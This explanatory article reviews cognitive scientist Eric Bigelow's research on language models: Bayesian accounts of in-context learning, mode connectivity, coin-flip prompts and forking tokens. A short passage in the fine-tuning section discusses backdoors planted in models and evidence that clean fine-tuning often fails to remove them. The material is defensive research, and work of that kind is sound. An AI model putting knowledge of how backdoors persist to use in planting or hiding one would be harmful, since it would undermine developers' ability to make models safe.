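# Eric Bigelow's career and research on language models

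## From cognitive science at Harvard to interpretability research at Goodfire

Eric J. Bigelow is a cognitive scientist who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict what comes next in text. Bigelow trained at Harvard University in the laboratory of the psychologist Tomer Ullman, and since November 2025 has published from Goodfire, a company specialising in interpretability, which is research into what a neural network represents and computes. Most of Bigelow's papers address how a researcher can work out what a language model has learned using only its behaviour and its internal numbers. Bigelow began with the problem of inference from behaviour, which psychologists face because they cannot observe people's ideas directly.

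The organisers of CogInterp, a 2025 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in San Diego, called this kind of research "cognitive interpretability". Bigelow was one of the eight organisers, according to the references in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026). The organisers placed it between two established kinds of work: behavioural evaluations, which measure whether a model can do a task, and mechanistic interpretability, which examines what the network's components do. Cognitive interpretability describes how the model does the task, at roughly the level at which a psychologist would describe a person's reasoning. For example, a model that adds two numbers correctly may have memorised the sum or may carry out a procedure, and a test score alone is not enough to tell which.

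### The concepts behind the work

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that turns a text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model's weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Training sets them, and further training, called fine-tuning, changes them. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so they differ from text to text while the weights stay the same. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that appears in two of Bigelow's recent papers, has about eight billion weights and represents every token by 4,096 activations after each layer.

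A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, and then one more English word, a capable model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. They also use the term when instructions, a long conversation or the opening chapters of a story shift the model's behaviour.

Bigelow usually describes such shifts using Bayesian inference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines Bayes' rule as how a rational agent should update beliefs about hypotheses in light of data. The agent starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true. Rescaling these products so they sum to one gives the posterior.

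A guessing game shows the arithmetic. Suppose a hidden program draws numbers at random between 1 and 100, and its first three are 4, 16 and 32. One hypothesis is "even numbers", of which there are 50. Another is "powers of two", of which there are seven, counting 1. Both fit the data. But the chance of drawing exactly these three is (1/50)³ under the first hypothesis and (1/7)³ under the second, about 364 times higher. Suppose also that a player thought "even numbers" ten times likelier at the outset, since it is such an ordinary rule. The odds now favour powers of two by about 36 to 1. In logarithms the sum is simpler still:

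log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

or, with natural logarithms, −2.3 + 5.9 = 3.6. These log-odds matter later, because they turn the combination of prior opinion and fresh evidence into plain addition.

To carry this over to a language model, treat the prompt x as the data. The hypotheses become latent concepts, unobserved explanations of what produced the text ("this is a translation exercise", for instance), and the model's output y is an average over them:

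p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), summed over the concepts c

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed this reading of in-context learning in 2021, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues build on it in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). In this literature, a model's "belief" in a concept means the probability p(c | x) and does not imply consciousness. The equation does not specify which concepts a model has, as Bigelow and colleagues point out in *Stories in Space*. A researcher who can freely choose the concepts and their priors can make a Bayesian explanation fit many results after the fact.

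That is one reason to study activations as well as behaviour, and to intervene on them. In activation steering, a researcher changes the activations while the model runs and observes the effect on the output. The usual method starts with two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. The researcher averages the activations for each set at one layer and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction d. During a later run, the researcher replaces the activations v at that layer with v + m·d, where m sets the strength of the change. If the output then shifts towards the concept that distinguishes the two sets, the direction has some causal influence on the output, which a correlation between activations and output could not establish.

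### Number games and maze robots

The guessing game above is a simplified version of an experiment in Bigelow's first published work. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, had devised a "number game" to study how people generalise from a few examples, and Bigelow ran a large version of it with Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Rochester. They released 272,700 answers with *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016). Participants saw a set such as {16, 12} and judged whether other numbers, shown one at a time, were likely to belong to it. Some answers followed rules, such as even numbers or powers of two, while others depended on how close the numbers were, as if the participant had in mind something like "numbers near 50".

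In the companion paper, *Inferring Priors in Compositional Cognitive Models* (2016), Bigelow and Piantadosi used these judgements, some 250,000 ratings, to infer what priors the participants must have had. Modellers normally choose a prior first, then compare the model's predictions with what people do. Bigelow and Piantadosi's models belong to a family called the "language of thought", in which a person builds complicated concepts out of simple mental operations, roughly as a programmer builds a program out of basic commands. The priors they inferred were the probabilities of the operations themselves, such as how readily people use addition rather than multiplication. This partly answers the worry about freely chosen priors, because they estimated the prior from the data rather than choosing it themselves.

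The models' average predictions correlated highly with people's answers, but a strongly compositional prior, which relies most on the building-block idea, missed some of the qualitative pattern. A high correlation over a quarter of a million ratings can hide that kind of failure, and anyone who fits Bayesian models to a language model's outputs runs the same risk.

The next paper in dblp's publication list, *Eric J. Bigelow*, dates from 2022, by which time Bigelow was at Harvard. In *People's Evaluation of Programs That Drive Agents' Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2022) compare two views of how people judge a mind or a machine from the outside. The view they call intuitive behaviourism holds that people rate an agent only by its performance, while intuitive cognitivism holds that people also consider the program that produces the performance.

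To find out, Bigelow and Ullman taught 200 people online, most of them with no programming experience, a simple language of blocks for steering a robot through a maze. The participants then saw 18 pairs of robots with their programs and chose the "better" program in each pair. The programs varied on three measures. Bigelow and Ullman based action efficiency and representation efficiency on ideas from reinforcement learning and the philosophy of mind. They devised the third measure, semantic generalisation, which concerns what other problems a program would solve. For example, a list of moves and a rule for following walls might get a robot out of one maze by the same route, but only the rule is likely to work in another maze.

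People's choices fitted intuitive cognitivism. People were sensitive to features of the programs and cared about the problems a program could solve beyond the given task. The experiment is evidence about people's standards, not about whether those standards are right. It tests the contrast between what an agent achieves and how it gets there, which CogInterp's organisers also drew for language models three years later.

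### Ullman's laboratory and the turn to language models

Ullman's group at Harvard is the Computation, Cognition, and Development Lab (CoCoDev). According to Harvard University's *Tomer Ullman* profile, he is the Morris Kahn Associate Professor of Psychology and studies common-sense reasoning, particularly intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. These are people's untaught understanding of how objects move and why other people act as they do. Members of the lab combine experiments on children and adults with formal models of the reasoning involved.

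Bigelow's entry on CoCoDev's undated *Lab Members* page describes an interest in "the relationship between intuition and formal reasoning in cognition" and in how people learn concepts in abstract subjects such as science, programming and mathematics. It does not mention language models. The number game, which is about mathematical concepts, and the maze robots, which are about programs, both fit the description well.

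Bigelow turned to neural networks in 2022, through people outside the lab. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a study of what fine-tuning changes inside a network, appeared that November with Bigelow as second author. The first author was Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who worked with Robert Dick in the department of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan. The other authors were Dick; David Krueger, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Cambridge; and Hidenori Tanaka, who held posts at Harvard's Center for Brain Science and at NTT Research, the American research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company.

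Most of the same people then worked on a question closer to Ullman's field, which was how models pick up patterns from a prompt. Bigelow wrote *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2024) with Lubana, Dick, Tanaka and Ullman. Their affiliations help to explain how the group formed, since Bigelow, Tanaka, Ullman and Lubana all listed Harvard's Center for Brain Science, alongside the psychology department, NTT's Physics and Informatics Laboratories or Michigan. They also shared an approach, treating a trained network as a natural object and running controlled experiments on it.

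Lubana has been the most constant of these collaborators. Lubana was first author and Bigelow second on the 2022 paper, and they swapped positions on the binary sequences paper. On *Belief Dynamics* (2025), Bigelow shared first authorship with Daniel Wurgaft of Stanford's psychology department, and Lubana was listed last, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Tanaka and Ullman also co-wrote that paper, and both had earlier worked with Bigelow and Ari Holtzman on *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, which is about how one token can change a model's answer.

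Bigelow also continued to pursue his older interests. dblp lists two papers from 2025 that study machines much as a psychology laboratory might have studied people ten years earlier. In one, Yang Xiang, Bigelow, Ullman and others studied how language models assign responsibility to people who contribute to a joint outcome. The models went by what each person actually did rather than by what would have happened without that person. The other, *Chain of Time*, is about physical simulation with image-generation models and returns to his earlier interest in intuitive physics. Its lead author, YingQiao Wang, is listed as an undergraduate on CoCoDev's page.

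### A survey of open problems in AI safety

Bigelow also co-authored a very different sort of publication, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which appeared in April 2024. It is a long survey led by Usman Anwar, with Krueger as last author. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers or users intend. The survey sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 resulting research questions. Seven of the challenges concern gaps in the scientific understanding of language models, six concern the methods for building and deploying them, and five concern their place in society, including misuse, economic disruption and weak governance.

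Several items on the list are close to Bigelow's own research. The first challenge is that researchers lack a good account of how in-context learning works. Others are that fine-tuning does not reliably make models safe, and that tools for interpreting models are missing or give unfaithful explanations. All three problems give a practical motive for the experiments in Bigelow's other papers. For instance, a company that fine-tunes a model to remove a dangerous behavior would want to know whether the behavior is gone or could return with the right prompt.

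Bigelow is seventeenth of the 42 authors that dblp lists for the survey's journal version, and Lubana is seventh. Bigelow's place in the list does not show which passages he wrote or whether he agrees with every claim about, say, AI governance, so it would be a mistake to quote the survey as a statement of his views on policy.

### Goodfire and the doctorate

Bigelow's affiliations changed in November 2025, when *Belief Dynamics* listed Goodfire, Harvard's psychology department and the Physics of Intelligence Group at NTT Research. By then Lubana had moved from Michigan to Goodfire, and Wurgaft listed Goodfire alongside Stanford. *The Shape of Beliefs*, a February 2026 paper led by Raphaël Sarfati with Bigelow as second author, also lists Bigelow at Goodfire. Bigelow seems to have moved gradually, belonging to both Goodfire and Harvard for a time.

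Goodfire is a start-up that researches and sells interpretability. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of its leaders, the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion less than two years after its founding. It wants to use interpretability to shape what models learn in training as well as to reverse-engineer them afterwards. Chief scientist Tom McGrath, one of the two leaders interviewed, co-wrote both *The Shape of Beliefs* and *Stories in Space*. Because Goodfire sells interpretability, it has a commercial interest in the idea that researchers can read and steer a model's internal states, which is relevant when judging papers that report success at this.

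Bigelow's job title at Goodfire is uncertain. The papers list his affiliation but not his position. Summify's *Eric Bigelow*, a machine-written summary of a video, describes him as "a fellow at Goodfire", which is weak evidence of his title and doesn't show the terms of the position.

*Stories in Space* cites a 2026 Harvard PhD thesis by Bigelow, *Towards a Cognitive Science of Large Language Models*. Harvard University's *Doctoral Alumni in Psychology*, a list that runs to 2025, does not include Bigelow. The two records are consistent if Bigelow finished in 2026, though the citation gives no month and no date for the degree itself. Bigelow and colleagues cite the thesis to support the claim that understanding language models has much in common with studying the human mind.

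## Early experiments on fine-tuning and on learning from a prompt

Bigelow's first paper on neural networks was about image classifiers rather than language models. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether fine-tuning removes an unwanted behavior from a network or leaves it in place, so that it could return. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. According to the paper's contribution statement, Lubana and Bigelow jointly led the implementation and evaluation, and both helped Krueger and Tanaka design the experiments. Lubana led the theory and wrote the first draft.

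### Straight lines between two networks

A network's loss is a number that measures how badly its predictions fit a dataset. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The loss landscape is the surface you get by treating the loss at each possible setting of the weights as a height. Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights where the loss is very low. Large networks have many minima, and two training runs on the same data usually end near different ones.

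Linear interpolation mixes two networks weight by weight:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂

At t = 0 this is the first network, at t = 1 it is the second, and at t = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. If the loss rises somewhere along the line, a loss barrier separates the networks. *BUMP* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes from Frankle and colleagues (2020):

barrier = max L(θ(t)) − ½·[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)], with the maximum over t from 0 to 1

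For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 2.4 between them, the barrier is 2.3.

Some barriers arise only from the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. Yet averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself can produce a network that performs badly, because the average blends unrelated neurons. Lubana and colleagues therefore also reordered one network's neurons to match the other's before interpolating.

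They wanted to know whether the remaining barriers reveal a difference in how two networks reach their answers. They defined two models as mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes in the input, meaning that those changes do not raise the loss. Suppose one classifier recognises a cow on any background but fails if the animal's shape changes, while another tolerates changes in shape but fails if the background changes. The two are mechanistically dissimilar, even though both may label every ordinary photograph correctly. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so two "similar" networks could still differ in their internal computations.

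The central claim is that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins their minima, even after reordering their neurons. The claim applies only to straight paths. With enough spare neurons, some low-loss path always exists between two minima, and the group found simple curved ones between networks that used different features.

Lubana and colleagues call the claim a conjecture in the body of the paper, although in the abstract they write that they "demonstrate" it. In the appendix, they prove the converse for a network with one hidden layer, showing that no low-loss straight path joins two models that rely on features of different complexity. They also warn that a fine-tuned model with no barrier between it and the original has probably kept its old mechanisms. This warning depends on the converse rather than on the conjecture itself.

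Lubana and colleagues accept that two models using different features of equal complexity could, in theory, have no barrier between them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same mechanisms. The networks' responses to altered images are therefore the better evidence in Lubana and colleagues' paper.

### A classifier that relies on a planted box

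The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats. Lubana and colleagues added a 3×3-pixel box to some of the training images, in a position that depended on the image's class. A network could then classify those images by their content or by the position of the box. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works, so they learned to use the box. The box represents real shortcuts, such as a background that often appears with a certain animal.

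Because the box was artificial, the researchers could change it without changing the photograph. They tested each network on images with no box, with the correct box, with a box in a random position, and with the correct box on an unrelated photograph. In the last test, a high score means the network relies on the box, and a score near 10% means the network ignores it.

They then fine-tuned the networks on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, the fine-tuned network had no barrier to the original and still responded to the box in much the same way. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that ignored the box, but such large changes also destroy much of what the network has learned, making fine-tuning little better than training from scratch.

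The network keeps its habit of following boxes because fine-tuning on photographs without boxes never penalizes it. Fine-tuning can improve the network's use of a photograph's content while leaving the connections that respond to boxes unchanged. The exception, in which every original training image had a box, supports this explanation. The network had learned nothing useful about content, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism, and a barrier appeared even at small learning rates.

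For a fuller comparison, the group trained networks on 47,500 images and kept 2,500 clean ones for fine-tuning. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when 60% of the original training images had a box:

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
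| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning looks slightly better than the group's own method on clean images, but a misplaced box cuts the fine-tuned network's accuracy from about 76% to 24% or less. Training a new network on the 2,500 clean images alone gave only 47.5% accuracy, so the original training still helped.

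### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

The method in the last row, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), tries to move the network away from its old minimum and put a barrier in between. It minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L(clean) + L(barrier) + L(invariance)/K

L(clean) is the ordinary loss on the clean images, and K is the number of classes. To compute L(barrier), the program picks a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the original ones, usually near the middle. It measures the loss there on the original training data and penalises any difference between that loss and 1, which raises the loss along the line but keeps it from growing indefinitely. L(invariance) penalises differences between the network's average activations for each class on the original and the clean images.

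If the conjecture is right, the barrier forces the network to change its mechanism but doesn't determine the new one. The invariance term steers the network towards a mechanism that ignores the cue. The group tested this by removing each term in turn. Without the barrier term, accuracy on images with the correct box rose from 71.5% to 93%, so the network was using the box again.

The invariance term mattered most on a dataset called Dominoes, which joins each photograph to a picture of clothing that indicates the photograph's class. When 80% of the training images had this cue, a network fine-tuned without the invariance term learned to go against the cue, scoring 71.3% on images without it but only 20.1% on images with it. A network fine-tuned with both terms scored 70.8% and 69.7%, respectively.

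CBFT did less well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. With the cue in 90% of training images, the network still followed it 46% of the time when the photograph was unrelated, compared with 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning at the medium learning rate. The comparison favours CBFT in one way, since CBFT reuses the original training images while the other methods fine-tune on clean images only.

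A bigger limitation is that someone has to know what the cue is before collecting data without it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this problem for language models, whose developers often do not know in advance which unwanted pattern a model will pick up. The planted box is also much easier to separate from a photograph than a real background. Lubana and colleagues left tests on natural images to future work.

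The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) presents CBFT as a way to reduce reliance on misleading features, but there seems to be no direct later test of the method. The closest evidence comes from research on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model to change its output. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove them, which fits the box experiments. Results in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) are less encouraging for CBFT, because they suggest that a barrier alone may not make a repair last. Every cleaned model had a barrier between it and the backdoored model, but only one cleaning method, which moved the model further away, gave exceptional robustness afterwards.

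Barriers also exist between some language models. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, interpolated between base models and the versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Four pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B, had no barrier. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose by about 2.7 along the path, and for two Qwen models with heavy further training on code or mathematics, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8. Wang measured only the loss on ordinary text and did not test how the models respond to altered inputs, so these results do not show whether instruction tuning usually leaves a base model's mechanisms alone.

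### Coin flips in a prompt

In his next project, Bigelow changed the prompt rather than the model's weights. For the paper *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, which appeared in 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024, he and his colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT models using only their outputs. They called this approach "cognitive interpretability", the term that the CogInterp workshop later adopted.

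This approach falls between benchmark scoring and the study of circuits. The researcher changes the prompt in small steps, records how the output probabilities change, and compares the result with explicit models of what the system might be doing. The precedent is research on children, though Bigelow and colleagues did not assume that language models think like people. Between about three and a half and five, children go from knowing a few number words to understanding how counting works, and psychologists have modelled this shift as one hypothesis overtaking another. Averaging over many children can turn sudden shifts into a smooth curve, so Bigelow and colleagues followed individual sequences.

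They chose coin flips because psychologists already knew a lot about how people judge them. A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce TTHTHHTH as HTTTTTTT, with a probability of 1/256 for each, but most people think the first looks more random. Psychologists call this subjective randomness, and one way to define it is:

randomness(x) = log P(x | random) − log P(x | non-random)

Both sequences have the same probability under a random process. But the second can be described briefly as "one head, then seven tails", so a simple non-random rule explains it better, which lowers its score. People also avoid long runs when they invent coin flips. Bigelow and colleagues relate this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several tails a head is due.

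In the generation task, the prompt asked for flips of a weighted coin with a stated probability of tails. The group collected 200 sequences from each model at each of 13 probabilities between 5% and 95%, and kept 50 flips from each sequence. They concentrated on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Its share of tails roughly followed the stated probability, but varied less between sequences than a real coin's would, and long runs were too rare. At exactly 50%, the models mostly alternated heads and tails, so the group used 51% for its main comparison.

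To explain these biases, they wrote a simple model with a short memory, which they called the Window Average model:

P(next flip is tails) = 2p − m, limited to between 0 and 1

Here p is the target probability and m is the share of tails in the last few flips. If p is 0.5 and four of the last five flips were tails, the next flip has a 0.2 probability of being tails. After five tails in a row, it must be heads. With a window of five flips, the Window Average model matched GPT-3.5's flips better than a real coin did. But GPT-3.5 repeated some long stretches, up to 20 flips, more often than the Window Average model would.

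In the judgment task, GPT-3.5 judged whether a sequence came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. When the sequence repeated a short pattern, the model first gave a high probability to "random", then switched quickly to "non-random" as the sequence grew. This happened for all nine patterns in the main test, though the sequence length at which it happened varied. With random sequences, the average probability of "random" stayed at about 0.6 as they grew, so length alone did not cause the switch. The switch was less clear for longer patterns, such as those of 12 flips.

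A similar change occurred when models had to continue a sequence. With few flips in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced random-looking output, but with enough repetitions of heads–tails–tails, it gave nearly all the probability to continuing the pattern. To test whether this happens because a long repetition makes a model forget its instructions, Bigelow and colleagues added long strings of alternating flips after ten multiple-choice questions. In most cases text-davinci-003 still gave a substantial probability to answering the question, which is evidence against that explanation.

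These findings are about models from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003 by January 2024, so nobody can repeat the main experiment exactly. The group found similar coin flipping in open models with more than 50 billion weights. The sharp switch in judgment appeared in one of them, a 70-billion-weight version of Tulu 2 that its developers had fine-tuned on preferences between answers. Bigelow and colleagues suggested that the switch requires both size and this kind of fine-tuning. One of their own results doesn't fit that suggestion. OpenAI's small text-ada-001 also gave an S-shaped curve, although its probability of "random" peaked near 0.5.

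### Averaging over hypotheses or selecting one

Bigelow and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the sharp switches. The Bayesian equation for in-context learning, in which a prediction is an average over latent concepts, describes model averaging: every hypothesis h contributes according to its probability, p(h | x). The alternative is model selection, in which the system finds the most probable hypothesis and predicts from it alone:

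h* = the h with the highest p(h | x), and p(y | x) = p(y | h*)

They argued that averaging would produce a gradual change and selection a sudden one, so the S-shaped curves were evidence of selection.

An example shows why this does not follow. Suppose a repeating pattern starts with a probability of 1/1000, against 999/1000 for a fair coin. Each flip that matches the pattern has a probability of 1 under the pattern and ½ under the coin, so it doubles the odds of the pattern. After n matching flips, the odds are 2ⁿ to 999.

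| Matching flips | Probability of the pattern | Next flip fits, by averaging | Next flip fits, by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 51% | 50% |
| 7 | 11% | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 100% |
| 13 | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| 16 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Averaging also gives an S-shaped curve here, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The odds double steadily, but doubling the odds hardly changes a probability near zero. The same happens in the judgment task if a model answers "non-random" with the probability it gives to the pattern. That probability rises from 11% to 89% in six flips without any selection.

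Appendix D of the paper contains the example behind the original contrast, and its curve for averaging looks gradual largely because of the prior. Bigelow and colleagues gave the pattern a prior of 0.25 and the coin 0.75, a choice they called arbitrary. With these priors, the pattern's probability rises to 57% after two matching flips and 73% after three, so the curve does not start flat. The appendix does not include a case with a small prior for the pattern, although a particular repeating pattern would surely be an unlikely explanation for flips described in the prompt as coming from a weighted coin.

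Strict selection would produce a vertical jump, but the curves from the GPT models were smooth. In the appendix, Bigelow and colleagues therefore proposed a "soft" version, which raises each p(h | x) to a power τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Setting τ = 1 gives averaging, and the prediction approaches strict selection as τ grows. With two hypotheses, τ multiplies the log-odds, so a larger τ makes the S-shaped curve steeper without moving its midpoint.

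The steepness of the curve is therefore the useful evidence for distinguishing averaging from selection. In the coin example, averaging raises the log-odds of the pattern by log 2, or about 0.69, with each flip. A faster rise would favour something closer to selection, if the two hypotheses are the right ones. Appendix D does not estimate τ from the GPT curves, so the paper does not establish whether they reflect averaging or selection. In *Belief Dynamics*, Bigelow and Wurgaft later built an equation for such curves by adding log-odds.

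The paper's practical concern does not depend on that choice. Bigelow and colleagues warned that a model's abilities could appear or vanish after a small addition to the prompt, or in the middle of a conversation. In the example above, a tester who stopped after seven flips would see output barely different from a fair coin's, but six more flips would make it almost entirely predictable.

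## How one token can change a model's answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. By the end of a long answer, the earlier text almost determines the last few tokens. Suppose a model is asked who the British head of state is, and early in its answer it writes "The current year is 2021". It will probably finish with "Queen Elizabeth" and give those words a probability close to 100%. Anyone who measures the model's confidence only at that point will miss how close it came to writing "2024" and answering "King Charles".

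In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for the places in a model's text where its answer is decided. They called a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token greatly changes the final answer. Bigelow was first author of the paper, which they presented at ICLR in 2025.

### Sampling the paths not taken

The researchers first have the model write a base answer by always choosing the most probable next token. At each position in that answer, they take up to ten of the most likely tokens, ignoring any with a probability below 5%, and have the model complete the answer 30 times from each. A second model extracts the final answer from every completion.

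The result at position t is an outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each final answer:

o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) · o(t, w), summed over the possible tokens w

Here o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after the model has written w at position t. The researchers estimate it from the 30 completions.

In an invented example, a model that has written "The current year is" gives "2021" a probability of 0.6 and "2024" a probability of 0.4. "Queen Elizabeth" is the final answer in 90% of the completions that follow "2021" and 10% of those that follow "2024". The outcome distribution before the year is chosen therefore gives "Queen Elizabeth" a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. Once the model writes "2021", that probability rises to 90%. If the two alternatives were "Well" and "So", and both led to the same distribution of answers, the choice between them would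 not change the probability.

The distribution over final answers before a token is a weighted average of the distributions after each possible token, so if the chosen token makes one answer more likely, at least one other token would have made it less likely. If the answer starts uncertain and ends certain, the distribution must shift somewhere along the way. Under the forking hypothesis, that shift can happen at a single token.

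Sampling whole completions takes more compute than looking for positions where the model is unsure of the next token, but it avoids picking out choices that make no difference to the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that looking for uncertainty often picks out such choices, for example between near-synonyms like "company" and "company's".

To find sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues measured how much the outcome distribution at each position differed from the one at the start. They fitted these differences with a statistical model that allows breaks, and counted an answer as having a change point if the probability of one or more breaks was nine times the probability of none.

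### Forks in GPT-3.5

They tested a version of GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks in four domains. In six of the tasks, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Domain | Task | Answers with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | CoinFlip: track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| Symbolic reasoning | LastLetter: join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
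| Mathematics | AQuA: multiple-choice algebra | 30% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | GSM8k: school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| Question answering | MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| Question answering | HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story generation | StoryCloze: a story with one of two set endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Some forks were where a reader would expect them. In one HotpotQA question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until the model had to name an actress born on a certain date. It wrongly wrote "Mia Sara", and from then on nearly every completion ended in that answer. The model's confidence in its top answer was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last.

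Other forks occurred at tokens that seem to carry no meaning. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was 3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption", and 504 if it wrote "by" instead. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from a small Llama model, in which a comma, a full stop or the word "The" begins a solution that leaves out part of the problem. These three examples don't show how common such forks are.

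The 63% for LastLetter is less surprising than it looks because in many of those answers, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the answer itself, then settled on one result. The paper's definition counts this as a change point, even though no seemingly unimportant word decided the answer in advance.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks could arise because a model selects one latent concept at a time, an idea they drew from the binary sequences. Averaging over concepts could also produce sudden changes, as with the coin flips, if a single token is much more likely under one concept than under another.

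### Rare tokens, noise and cost

Forcing very unlikely words into the text could make any model look unstable. The 5% cut-off and the weighting by probability largely prevent this in the outcome distribution. The researchers also checked whether change points occurred at tokens the model had given a low probability, and found a slight correlation in the opposite direction. This check is limited because a base answer made up of the most likely tokens cannot contain a truly rare choice.

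The survival rate in the table estimates the chance of getting through the whole base answer without drawing a token that would greatly shift the outcome distribution, by the equivalent of moving about 42 percentage points from one answer to another. The averages are between 0.13 and 0.33, and Bigelow and colleagues conclude from them that an uncertainty estimate based on one sample may be very unstable. But CoinFlip has a survival rate of 0.20 and no change points. GPT-3.5 was certain of most CoinFlip answers from the first token, so fresh runs would nearly always agree. The survival rate can be low even when the final answer is reliable, because small chances of a large shift add up over every token of one fixed text.

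Analysing one base answer took about a million tokens, or $2 at the time, and the whole study cost about $500. Even so, 30 completions per branch is a small sample. For an answer with a true probability of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the curve will fluctuate even where the true probability is constant.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in the earlier plots was noise. They sampled 200 completions per branch on 100 MMLU questions, using two models of about eight billion weights each, and generated 1.77 billion tokens. With this many samples, the curves became smooth nearly everywhere except at a few sharp forks. The remaining variation shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise would. Most tokens therefore have little effect on the answer, and the apparent constant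 instability in the earlier plots came largely from small samples.

The group used this finding to build a statistical model that first looks for forks and then pools neighbouring positions between them. The analysis then needs about a quarter of the computation and locates forks just as accurately, though this smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data at the very largest forks. According to the paper's statement on AI use, Silico, Goodfire's autonomous research agent, produced the research and the first draft under human direction, so Bigelow's own share is hard to judge.

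### Looking for the alternatives in the activations

Bigelow and colleagues speculated in the 2024 paper that a language model may settle its answer as it writes, whereas people usually have some idea of what they mean to say before they speak. The model's outputs alone can't show whether its activations already contain information about the answers it might reach.

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. Amir Zur of Stanford was first author, and Bigelow was last author and a co-corresponding author. The team first presented the work at an ICML workshop in July 2025.

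Their first experiment used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards a chosen answer. They computed the vector from 500 completions that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't. They then started steering at each token of the base answer and recorded how much more often the model gave the chosen answer than without steering.

In one question, a trader sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. At the 114th token the model wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution moved sharply to "3% loss". Steering towards the correct answer had worked fairly well until then, but its success fell almost to zero at that token. Across the tokens of this example, the correlation between steering success and the unsteered probability of the correct answer was 0.57,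 with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four examples from GSM8k, AQuA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.64.

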